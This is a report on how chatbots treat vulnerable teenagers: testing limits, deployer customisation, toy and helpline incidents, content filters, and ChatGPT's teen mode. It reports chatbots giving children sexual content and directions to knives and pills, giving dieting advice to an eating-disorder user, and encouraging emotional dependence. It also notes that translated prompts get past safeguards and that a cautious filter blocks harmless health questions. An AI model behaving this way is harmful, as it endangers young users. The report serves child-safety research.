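Before release, a developer can find out whether a known failure occurs and whether it is rarer than in the previous version, but proving that the failure is rare enough is much harder. Suppose a developer simulates 3,000 conversations with teenagers and sees no dangerous reply. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If teenagers had 500,000 such conversations a week, as many as 500 could include a dangerous reply.

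Even that limit holds only if the simulated conversations resemble real ones. According to Peart and colleagues, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 raised compliance with its rules on delusions, psychosis and mania from 27% to 93% in internal tests. In Peart and colleagues' own experiment, the later GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standards in no more than 6% of conversations with scattered signs. The two tests used different situations and standards, so the figures are not directly comparable. But someone who saw only OpenAI's figures could badly overestimate how well the model would handle a teenager who reveals her troubles gradually.

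Some harms also develop in the user, and scripted tests cannot reproduce them. Peart and colleagues cite a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults in which those given a deliberately flattering assistant became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. In a four-week study of 981 people, those who used a chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising, though this may be because lonely people used it more.

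A developer could run trials of this kind before release, but models change quickly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If it had released each version while running a three-month trial of it, the next version would often have come out before the results. Delaying each release until its trial ended would solve this, but would also delay improvements, including safety fixes.

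A more practical approach would be to run long trials on some versions and use quicker tests to check whether later ones behave differently. The quick tests would need long conversations, scattered warning signs and measures other than user satisfaction, and a legal duty to test could specify all three. Developers would still have to watch for problems after release. In April 2025, OpenAI could spot problems within days because it ran ChatGPT itself, but a developer whose model runs in another company's app would depend on reports from that company.

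## What deployers change when they build on a model

A developer's tests cover a model before anyone builds a product on it. The deployer then adds instructions, documents and memory, and may train the model further. Any of these changes can affect how the chatbot treats a vulnerable user, even if the deployer only wants a friendlier or better-informed product.

### How ordinary customisation changes behaviour

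Suppose the maker of the homework app wants its tutor to sound less like a textbook, so it writes a new system prompt that turns the tutor into Max, a relaxed older pupil who never lectures and always takes the user's side. When the 14-year-old asks how little she can eat, the model's post-training pushes it towards caution, but the persona pushes it to go along with her. A model that follows instructions closely may then support a crash diet as Max, even though nobody at the company decided that he should.

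Changes that seem unrelated to safety can also affect it. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, cites experiments in which small edits to a system prompt, or a change in its length, made models less safe.

Fine-tuning is a deeper change because it alters the model's weights. The app maker might train the model on 5,000 of its best tutoring sessions to teach it the house style. In nearly all of these sessions, a pupil asks for something and the tutor provides it. The training strengthens that pattern and, because the examples contain no refusals, does nothing to maintain the model's habit of refusing. Researchers first showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can weaken a model's safety training.

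Developers have since replaced the models in that experiment, so its results don't show how much safety a current model would lose, but the problem remains. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that ordinary Wikipedia text undid a safeguard. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) still lists later modification among the ways a downloadable model can lose its safety training. A deployer that fine-tunes a model therefore has to test it again, whatever results the supplier published.

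When a user asks a question, many apps also search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the model's input. This can make answers more accurate, but Goh and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adding this step made models less safe. If the homework app's collection included a sports-nutrition textbook, the model might give a 14-year-old a weight-loss plan meant for an adult athlete.

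Memory can help or harm the user, depending on what the deployer saves. If the app stores "wants to lose weight" as a preference, the tutor may keep bringing up weight loss for weeks. If it stores nothing, the tutor can't connect a skipped lunch on Monday with a dizzy spell on Thursday.

A deployer can also lose a supplier's filters by moving from its hosted service to a downloadable model, as the app maker might do to save money or keep pupils' data private. Zhou and colleagues add that compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware can introduce new weaknesses. They built a series of checks around small models and then disconnected some of the checks. When they cut off one check's access to the documents each reply was supposed to be based on, its accuracy in deciding whether to release the reply fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, though the check itself was unchanged. A deployer could therefore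 keep every filter and still weaken the system by connecting them badly. These experiments used single questions, so they don't cover problems that build up over a conversation.

Goh and colleagues recommend testing the whole application by sending it messages as a user would, because its parts affect one another. GovTech tested two chatbots this way, with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 more that used known tricks for getting round safeguards. The chatbots responded quite differently because their configurations and contexts differed.

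The deployer still has to choose the right tests. GovTech would not run its medical-advice tests on a biology tutor, because people expect it to discuss medical topics. Skipping those tests is sensible for most biology questions, but it could leave the homework app's calorie question untested.

### A teddy bear running on GPT-4o

In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of toys with built-in chatbots in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The testers talked with Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore-based company FoloToy. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could select another model.

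When running on GPT-4o, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. When they raised drugs or sex early in a conversation, it tended to give a little information and change the subject. In longer conversations, some lasting an hour, it discussed sexual practices in explicit detail and introduced ones the researchers hadn't mentioned. Murray and colleagues accept that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. Kumma also explained step by step how to light a match, but it was running on a model from another developer, Mistral, at the time.

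Two other toys were more guarded. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model of the same name, usually said it wasn't sure or suggested a game. Miko 3, a small robot, tended to refer the child to a grown-up, although it suggested where to find matches when its user's age was set to 5. Miko 3 also retained almost nothing between prompts, which made it duller to talk to but left little chance for a conversation to escalate.

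Curio names OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so its toy may also have used an OpenAI model. Neither Curio nor Miko clearly says which model its toy uses. The contrast suggests that the toymakers' choices mattered, but differences between the models could also explain it.

It is also hard to blame Kumma's failures on FoloToy alone. FoloToy chose to put GPT-4o in a teddy bear, and some of Kumma's answers might have been acceptable from a chatbot for adults. But Kumma's worst answers came in long conversations, and OpenAI had already admitted that its safeguards could weaken in those. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that nobody under 13 may use its models, yet it was supplying companies that make products for young children. It offered those companies tools for detecting harmful content, but it was unclear whether they had to use them.

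PIRG published its findings on 13 November and announced the next day that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy. OpenAI confirmed to NPR (2025) that the toymaker had broken its policies. OpenAI told Fox Business that it monitors use of its API and enforces its rules on protecting minors, but this suspension followed tests by outsiders who had bought the toy. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) reported that FoloToy had also suspended sales of the bear.

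Kumma later returned, and FoloToy's website said the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to AFP. OpenAI could withdraw its own model, but it could not make FoloToy fix the bear or keep it off the market.

Tests the following month found similar problems in other toys. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that PIRG tested a talking rabbit from Alilo, which makes products for children up to age 6 and advertised the toy as using GPT-4o mini. Particle News' summary, *Expanded tests find AI toys deliver sexual content*, says the rabbit moved from child-friendly chat to sexual topics during long conversations, and another toy, Miiloo, gave detailed instructions for using knives and matches. NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* describes the broadcaster's own tests of five toys, including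 a FoloToy sunflower. These results show that the problem extended beyond Kumma, but not whether Kumma became safer after changing models.

### Tessa, the helpline chatbot that changed

An older case shows how a chatbot can change without the organisation whose name is on it noticing. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) ran a helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in its last full year, according to NPR's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. In spring 2023 NEDA decided to close the helpline and direct people to Tessa, a chatbot that university researchers had built with NEDA's funding.

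The researchers had limited what Tessa could say. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) quotes Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, as saying that they wrote every response in advance because AI wasn't ready for people with eating disorders. The company Cass operated the chatbot for NEDA for free. In 2022 Cass upgraded its systems and added a feature that could generate new answers.

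In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon advised her to lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. She sent screenshots to NEDA, which announced within 24 hours, on 30 May, that it had taken Tessa down.

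Cass and NEDA still dispute whether NEDA knew about the upgrade. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, said NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. In a statement to Cheddar News, NEDA said its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming".

An earlier warning came in October 2022, when NEDA passed on screenshots in which Tessa told the head of another eating-disorder charity to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws said this was pre-written text, while Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. Rauws also told Michigan Public that NEDA reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature early in 2023. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, NEDA saw the new feature's output months before Maxwell did.

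On either account, the researchers studied the scripted version of Tessa, so their findings gave no assurance about the version people were using by 2023. A supplier can still change a chatbot after its customer has tested it, even though today's models are far more capable than those of 2023.

Tessa's diet tips also show that the safety of advice can depend on who is asking. As Maxwell said, the tips might sound benign to most people, but they could worsen an eating disorder. A general model that gave the same tips might pass every safety test.

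### Apps with a person on call

Deployers can also add protections that no developer can build into a model, such as phoning a parent or asking a school counsellor to find a pupil. This requires knowing who the user is, holding an emergency number and having staff ready to ring it.

Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) compares apps with and without such arrangements. Between January and April 2026, its researchers and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab used test accounts for children aged 8 to 15 to exchange more than 3,100 messages with five apps. The conversations covered 13 conditions and situations, from anxiety to psychosis, and in some, the problem emerged only gradually. Psychiatrists from the lab reviewed every transcript.

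| App | Who replies to the young person | Response to a crisis | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar, through schools and clinics | A trained coach, using suggestions from AI | The coach keeps texting while staff contact the guardian and school | Minimal |
| Alongside, through schools | A chatbot with prompts written by clinicians | The app alerts school staff, and a person follows up with the guardian | Low |
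| Wysa, consumer version | A chatbot | The user picks from a menu that includes "You misunderstood" | Unacceptable |
| Earkick and Youper, consumer apps | A chatbot | No human follow-up | Not rated; both left app stores |

The consumer apps often missed what Common Sense Media calls "breadcrumbs", separate remarks that together point to an emergency. One tester told Wysa about vomiting, extreme exercise and red marks on the knuckles, which are a recognised sign of repeated self-induced vomiting. Wysa offered breathing exercises and asked how the user felt about the changes. It began its crisis procedure only when a tester named a laxative. A user who had expressed suicidal intent could end that procedure by choosing "You misunderstood", and Wysa then moved on to another topic.

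In November 2025, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unacceptable for supporting teenagers' mental health. *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), its press release for a newer assessment, says purpose-built apps are frequently no safer. Designing an app for mental health, even with clinical advice, evidently did not correct these failures by itself.

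Wysa disputes the rating. Its chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, said in *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing* (Prothero, 2026) that the testers had used a self-help tool for adults rather than Wysa's separate service for young people, which schools and counselling services buy. That is a fair point about the company's range as a whole, but the consumer app's terms allow 13-year-olds to use it, and the app never asks for a user's age. Wysa said it had fixed the fault that made the app lose users' safety plans and was strengthening other protections.

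When crises were simulated in Sonar and Alongside, the test account's guardian received a phone call within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. Sonar's coach stayed in the conversation and told the young person about the call. If staff can't reach an emergency contact, they notify the local authorities. Because a person makes these decisions, they can allow for homes where calling a parent might be dangerous. Alongside's chatbot asks the pupil a set of questions and explains that the school counsellor will see the answers but not the earlier chat. It also closes the chat once a pupil has sent 60 messages in three hours.

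According to the full report, Sonar's coaches hold degrees in psychology, social work or similar subjects, complete 40 to 60 hours of training, and work under a licensed clinical team that watches conversations as they happen. The coaches are not licensed clinicians themselves, so the press release oversimplifies when it credits apps that "integrate licensed human professionals". The results therefore support using trained staff with clinical supervision and a way to reach a child's family, but not necessarily having a therapist in every chat.

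Even these apps made serious mistakes. Alongside marked at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", which might have led a counsellor to overlook it. It also did not consistently alert schools to signs of eating disorders. The company says it has since corrected this, but Common Sense Media has not confirmed the fix. Sonar's coaches may gradually start approving the AI's suggestions without much thought.

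The testers also measured how the apps responded, not whether young people got better. In a separate study of Alongside, overall distress across all pupils fell slightly after one month but showed no significant improvement after three months. Pupils who began with high distress improved at both points. Sonar has no peer-reviewed evidence yet.

### How far a careful deployer can rescue a poor model

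Common Sense Media attributes the better ratings to how Sonar and Alongside use people, not to better technology. It found that the AI in both kinds of app could miss warning signs, but the school-based apps had someone who could catch the mistake. This is the best evidence here that a deployer can make up for a model's weaknesses. However, the assessment did not test a strong and a weak model in the same app with the same staff, so it can't show how poor a model could be before the staff could no longer compensate for it.

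The answer probably depends on whether a person reads every message or relies on the software to flag a crisis. Sonar's coaches read every message, so a pupil can get help even if the AI detects nothing. Alongside's school staff usually learn of a crisis only if the software flags it. Suppose 100 pupils disclose a crisis to a chatbot like Alongside's. If it flags 80, even an immediate phone call won't help the other 20. A better model that flagged 95 would leave only 5 without help, with the same staff and procedure.

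Having a person read everything is hard on a large scale. Sonar's coaches each handle about 15 active conversations at busy times, and the service reaches about 25,000 young people. Wysa's consumer app has more than 6 million users. If 1% of them wrote in the same hour, Wysa would need 4,000 coaches to match Sonar's average. Many of those coaches would have to work at night, since Sonar says 77% of its young people write late in the evening or early in the morning.

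The makers of general-purpose chatbots and small apps are unlikely to have a person involved in every conversation. A five-person homework company could still avoid a risky persona, retest after each change and pass on flagged chats. But it would probably have nobody available to phone a parent at midnight, so a pupil who wrote in then would depend mostly on the model and its filters.

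## Whether content filters can make up for a weak model

A five-person homework-help company with no overnight staff can still run a content filter. If the filter stopped nearly every dangerous reply, the company could rent a cheap, poorly trained model and its pupils would be about as safe as with a better one. Filters are nearly that effective against some harms, but for others they tend to fail in the same conversations as the model.

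### From a score to an action

Many filters are models that give each message numerical scores. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one from the AI company Reflection. It takes a user's message, along with any reply from the chatbot, and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each type of harm in its policy. The deployer chooses a threshold, and the filter flags any message with a score at or above it. The default is 0.5, but a deployer could set a lower threshold for self-harm than for fraud. Reflection designed the filter for reviewing stored conversations, though a live filter can use scores in the same way.

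In an invented example, the 14-year-old's question about how few calories a person can live on scores 0.35 for self-harm, so an input filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets it through. The model replies with a plan for eating 500 calories a day, which scores 0.8, and the output filter blocks it. The plan is easier to judge than the question because it contains the harmful advice itself, while the question might lead only to a biology lesson. The input filter still matters. When Zhou and colleagues made their system continue after its input check rejected a message, it wrongly released substantially more replies.

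After flagging a message, a system can block it, change the reply or escalate to a person. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a filter for mental-health chatbots that can add a line recommending professional help or replace the whole reply with a standard message. Ash, a mental-health chatbot, has a separate classifier that shows a banner with crisis contacts while the model continues the conversation (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, *Beyond Simulations*, 2026). Alongside escalates by alerting school staff.

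The right threshold depends on the action it triggers. A deployer can show a banner at a low score, since an unnecessary banner does little harm, and keep phone calls for high scores. An unnecessary call to a girl's parents about suicide could do a lot of harm, especially if her parents are the cause of her distress.

### Missed harms and false alarms

A filter can let a harmful message through (a missed harm) or flag a harmless one (a false alarm). Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces missed harms but adds false alarms, because more messages of both kinds then score above it. Ovalle and colleagues measured this trade-off on 3,195 user messages and 4,338 replies, all in English.

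| Harmless messages flagged (at most) | Harmful user messages missed | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.4% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 2.5% |

These are a developer's results on its own test, and deployers may see different rates with real users. Ovalle and colleagues advise deployers to choose a threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

Because harmful messages are rare, a filter's false alarms can far outnumber its correct flags. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million messages, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 106 would be correct. A school counsellor who received all these alerts would probably soon stop reading them carefully. The same filter might be acceptable for blocking replies, since 99% of harmless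 messages would still get a reply.

Some companies add a slower second check to reduce false alarms. In the system that *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* describes, a quick classifier passes anything it flags to a reasoning model. On a public set of single messages, the second check cut false alarms from 10.0% of safe messages to 1.6%, while missed harms rose only from 11.2% to 12.3%. But this kind of check can't catch harms that the first classifier missed, because it receives only flagged messages.

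A deployer must also decide what the filter does when a message is unclear. Lyu and colleagues' filter uses a language model to establish facts, such as whether the user has mentioned a means of suicide, and then applies fixed rules written with two clinicians. If a fact is uncertain, the filter defaults to the more dangerous possibility. It raised a false crisis alarm in 48.1% of cases, compared with 28.4% for a language model that applied the same rules directly.

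Lyu and colleagues also tried their filter on 500 health questions that sound risky but that most models in a safety panel had judged harmless. After the team revised the rules and reworded the instructions for establishing facts, the share of replies the filter blocked rose from 6% to 16%. Most of the increase came from the rewording. The clinicians saw these results and kept the cautious setting. That may be right for a crisis service, but a homework app that blocked replies to one in six harmless health questions would frustrate biology pupils.

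### How good a filter a weak model needs

Suppose, again with invented figures, that model A gives harmful replies in 1% of risky conversations and model B in 10%. A filter that misses 10% of harmful replies would reduce these rates to 0.1% and 1%. For B to match A with this filter, B's own filter must miss only 1%. That is demanding, since Reflection's filter missed 2.5% of harmful replies even when it flagged 10% of harmless ones.

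B needs an even better filter if its failures are hard to spot. It might congratulate the girl on her willpower when she mentions skipping lunch, rather than write out a starvation diet. If the filter misses half of B's harmful replies because they are subtle, 5% remain, five times A's rate with no filter.

A safer model's few failures may be subtle if its developer has already trained out the blatant ones. A content filter would then do little for that model and more for a less safe one, which would narrow the gap between them. To find out whether this is the case, a deployer has to run the filter on harmful replies from the model it plans to use.

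Several tests show that filters do worse when harm is less explicit. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes an open-source filter meant to catch replies that help someone attempt suicide. The filter made almost no mistakes on 1,200 artificial examples, but it missed about 11% of a smaller, handwritten set of indirect and coded ones. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), one of the models tested let through a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, apparently because the statement contains no slur. The paper also finds that dedicated filters raise fewer false alarms than general-purpose models but can miss more harm outside the categories they officially cover.

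Filters also have a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models there are harmful prompts that no filter can tell from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals. How often filters fail with ordinary teenagers has to be measured.

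The best evidence on whether a filter and a model fail together comes from real conversations with Ash. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that makes it, sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model picked out 800 that might involve suicide or self-harm. Ash's classifier had flagged 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80 real cases that the classifier had missed. If all 456 flagged conversations were also real cases, the classifier missed about 15%.

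Ash's model gave crisis contacts in 77 of those 80 conversations. One user invented a code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and how close the user was to it. The classifier missed messages that used only the code, but the model interpreted them correctly and responded properly. The two layers therefore failed mostly in different conversations, which supports using both. But here a capable model, trained on therapy data, was making up for the filter. If the model had responded properly in only 30% of the missed cases, 56 of the 80 users would have received no crisis contacts from either layer. Stamatis and colleagues doubt that filters can fully compensate for a model that systematically produces unsafe replies.

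### Where filters work well

Filters can be very accurate when the harm is narrow and its signs are clear. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a crisis filter from Verily, the health company where most of them work, on 1,800 simulated messages. Half of the messages were about crises such as suicide, psychosis or eating-disorder behaviour. The filter caught 99.0% of the crisis messages and flagged 0.8% of the others. OpenAI's general moderation filter caught 41.9% of the crisis messages, and a filter from the chipmaker NVIDIA caught 75.9%.

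The first test was fairly easy, since about 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright and the harmless ones were about topics such as appointments and insurance. On a second set of 794 messages written by people, Verily's filter still caught 98.2% of crises, but its false-alarm rate rose to 14.1%. If 2% of messages involved a crisis, about 72% of its flags would be correct at the false-alarm rate from the first test, but only about 12% at the rate from the second. OpenAI's filter did much better on the second set than on the first, catching 88.2% of crises. A single published error rate is therefore a poor guide to how a filter will perform in another company's app.

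Reflection's filter also did well on clearly defined harms. With at most 5% of harmless replies flagged, it caught 51 of 52 harmful sexual replies, and the best competing filters caught 50. The gap was much larger for self-harm, where Reflection's filter caught 69 of 74 harmful replies and the best competing filter caught 38. Part of this gap may come from the test, which follows the policy that Reflection's filter learned in training. The competing models mostly had to apply that policy from written instructions.

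The most direct test of whether a filter can make up for a weak model comes from the health company Sword Health. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* reports that the company's researchers simulated conversations between a troubled user and two models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5-chat. An outside layer checked each message alongside the earlier ones. When it confirmed a risk, it gave the model a crisis protocol to follow in its reply. Psychologists then judged whether the model had responded properly.

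Without the layer, the estimated chance of a proper response was 28.3% for Qwen and 62.9% for GPT-5-chat. With it, the chances rose to 87.5% and 88.5%. The weaker model with the layer did better than the stronger model without it, and the difference between the two models almost disappeared when both had the layer. The estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range of 66% to 96% for Qwen with the layer, but the improvement is too large to be explained by chance.

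This supports the case for deployer controls, within limits. The layer worked by instructing the model, so it depended on both models being able to follow a crisis protocol. The two versions of each conversation were identical until the layer first confirmed a risk, so the comparison mainly shows how much the protocol helps after detection. The layer detected risk at some point in 92% of risky conversations, but in only 57% of the individual messages that psychologists considered risky. In about a fifth of risky conversations, its first flag came at least two turns late. Before the first flag, the user gets the model's unaided responses, and a better model helps most in those turns.

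### What general filters miss in teenagers' conversations

Most filters look for harms that adults meet online, such as threats and hate speech. In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five general filters on 2,921 short exchanges between young people and chatbots. Some exchanges came from the chat histories of 15 volunteers aged 13 to 21, and the rest were artificial. The general filters caught between 5% and 66% of the risky exchanges, depending on the filter and its instructions. A filter that Yu and colleagues trained on similar data, also called YouthSafe, caught 89%.

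| Type of harm | Missed by general filters | Missed by YouthSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, grooming and mental health | 25% to over 84% | 12% |
| False information and inappropriate advice | 53% to 99% | 4% |
| Harm to development, social life and learning | 57% to 100% | 17% |

General filters did somewhat better on openly abusive language, missing 30% to 75% of it. The comparison favours YouthSafe because its training data came from the same sources as the test, and newer general filters may have improved. YouthSafe's results imply that it flagged about 21% of the harmless exchanges. A homework app that blocked every flagged reply at that rate would interrupt about one in five of a pupil's harmless exchanges.

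Some of the misses reflect disagreement about what counts as harm. In one exchange from the study, a young user hoped to marry a girl, and the chatbot replied that it wouldn't be surprised if they did. Yu and colleagues class this reply as undue influence, and even YouthSafe missed it, but many parents would see nothing wrong with it. YouthSafe also flagged a role-play with a film murderer that its reviewers considered harmless. Before a deployer can measure its filter's errors, somebody has to decide which replies a teenager should not receive.

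*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mental-health conversations, general safeguards often fail to distinguish a person talking through painful experiences from one in a real crisis. A filter with a low threshold would therefore interrupt a teenager who has finally started to talk, but raising the threshold could miss one in danger. Whether a reply is harmful can also depend on the product. Goh and colleagues give the example of a shop's refund chatbot that answers a question about self-harm kindly and safely. A general filter would allow the reply, although the shop may not want its chatbot to discuss the subject.

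### Filters in other languages

Verily and Reflection tested their filters only in English. Some other filters officially cover 17 or 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that much of their training data is machine-translated English safety data. A translated example is unlikely to contain the slang that a teenager in Manila or Marseille would use for self-harm. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment in which unsafe English prompts got past a widely used model's safeguards less than 1% of the time, but 79% of the time when translated into languages with little training data.

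The safety gap between English and other languages now seems smaller. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human reviewers, finds that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that they protect least against deliberate attempts to bypass them. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in 10 languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

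Both papers mainly concern what models refuse to do, so they contain little about separate filters. A weak model and an English-trained filter could both fail on the same Tagalog message, which would be another common mode failure. A company whose pupils write in several languages needs the filter's error rates for each language, but filter developers seldom publish these for conversations with teenagers.

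### Harm that builds up over weeks

A filter works best on content that is harmful in itself and appears in one reply, such as instructions for hiding an eating disorder. Dependence on a chatbot develops over many conversations. Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a companion chatbot every night, and it tells her that it enjoyed the evening and asks what she will do tomorrow. After six weeks, she has stopped seeing her friends and sleeps four hours a night, but the filter would have scored each friendly reply close to zero for harm.

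Adding up the scores would not solve the problem. If 2,000 replies scored 0.01 each, they would total 20, but so would 2,000 replies to a pupil practising her French. The two girls differ mostly in what has happened in their lives, which the chatbot's replies may not show. This also makes it hard to train a filter. A reviewer can label a crash diet as harmful after reading it once, but to label the first girl's conversations correctly, the reviewer would need to know how she was living before she started using the chatbot.

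Filters can track risk through a single conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compares filters by the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 50% is no better than guessing. On conversations written by people, the figure was 69.5% for Meta's Llama Guard 3, 91.9% for the paper's own filter, CRA-Net, and 99.7% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Some filters therefore still work in long conversations, and a deployer can gain a lot by choosing a good one.

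Complete products have performed worse than the best of these filters. Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI handled single, explicit messages about mental health somewhat better than long conversations, where their safeguards weakened dramatically. Its testers saw only the finished products, so the fault could lie in the models, the filters or both.

Even a filter that reads a whole conversation usually retains nothing from earlier ones. Sword Health's layer did not track risk across repeated conversations, and YouthSafe's testers scored one exchange at a time. YouthSafe can therefore catch a chatbot that begs a user not to leave, but it would probably miss a pleasant one that has gradually replaced a user's friends. To detect that, a deployer would have to analyse weeks of a teenager's private conversations, or at least her hours of use, and decide how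 much use is too much. Keeping such records creates a privacy risk for every user, including those in no danger.

### Which harms a filter can cover

A filter can largely make up for a weak model when the harm is visible in one message and the system has something safe to send instead. Sexual content, explicit instructions for self-harm and open statements of suicidal intent all meet these conditions. A refusal is a good enough answer to a child's request for sexual content, and crisis contacts are useful whichever model wrote the rest of the reply. The deployer still needs a filter shown to detect the specific harm accurately, since some general filters miss more than half of these messages.

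Filters can partly make up for a weak model when signs of distress are indirect or scattered. A specialised filter that checks the whole conversation can catch many of these signs, and a crisis protocol can then improve the model's reply. When the filter misses the signs or detects them late, the user's safety depends on the model.

Flattery is much harder to filter, because even if a filter caught every flattering reply, something would have to replace it. A standard message would be useless to a teenager who wants to know whether she was unfair to a friend. Having the model rewrite the reply would help only if it could give honest advice when asked, which depends on its training. When a teenager becomes dependent on the chatbot, there may be no particular reply to replace, so the company has to change how the chatbot behaves over time or limit how long she can use it.

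## Whether parental controls, teen modes and age checks work

A filter screens messages, so it does little for a teenager who chats pleasantly with a chatbot until 3 a.m. every night. Companies offer other tools: parental controls can block the app at bedtime, a teen mode can make the chatbot act less like a friend, and alerts can notify an adult when a conversation turns dangerous. These tools work only if the company knows that the user is a teenager, and some also need a parent to set them up.

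### ChatGPT before and after its teen mode

The most detailed test of such tools concerns ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. It is a collection of settings, prompts, filters and interface features rather than a separate app or model. In its announcement, OpenAI promised break reminders and new parental alerts about eating disorders, and said that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

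Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, then sent the same prompts from the same kinds of accounts after the launch, for more than 4,000 prompts in all. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. The table shows how ChatGPT replied to those 201 prompts on 13-year-olds' accounts linked to a parent's.

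| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The drop in hotlines amounts to about 20 prompts and is harder to attribute to chance. The change in hotlines also varied widely by topic. The share of replies that named one fell from 63% to 3% on depression but rose from 4% to 58% on drug use. On suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, although the share offering some kind of help stayed at 88%. ChatGPT fell short of Common Sense Media's 95% standard in both periods.

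Psychiatrists and a paediatrician who reviewed the replies thought much of the advice was clinically sound, and in some areas better than before. When a tester posing as a 13-year-old asked for a minimum number of calories, much as the girl using the homework app had, ChatGPT refused and repeatedly told the tester to talk to her mother and see a doctor.

Replies after the launch were about half as long but harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts included a question, often whether the user was in physical danger at that moment, but afterwards only 13% did. Doctors ask such questions because the answers change how urgent a case is.

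ChatGPT's friendliness hardly changed after the launch. Common Sense Media sent 168 prompts about growing up and relationships from accounts aged 13 and 17, and most of the later replies matched the earlier ones in substance, some almost word for word. Both before and after, when a tester said her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it told her, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested telling an adult about a threatening stranger or an aggressive brother, but rarely about the tester's attachment to ChatGPT.

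By contrast, ChatGPT refused every request for explicit sexual roleplay in both periods, though it would play a boyfriend or girlfriend if a tester asked whether it was cheating on her. As with filters, harm visible in a single message was easier to stop than harm that came from the tone of a whole conversation.

### What the comparison says about compensation

The before-and-after figures are only a rough test of whether measures added around a model, such as OpenAI's teen mode, can make up for the model's weaknesses. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and late September, and Common Sense Media could not separate the two effects. A new model could have caused the drop in hotlines while the teen mode improved other things, or the reverse.

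The first round of tests measured ChatGPT with some teen protections in place. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) shows that teenagers who gave their age at sign-up were already getting extra safeguards in January. The tests therefore compare an older set of teen protections with a newer one. The steady refusal of sexual roleplay could come from the model, the older protections or both.

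Common Sense Media also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed with one another. This matters little for the hotline figures, since a reply either names a hotline or doesn't, but it matters more for judgments such as whether a reply sounds like a friend.

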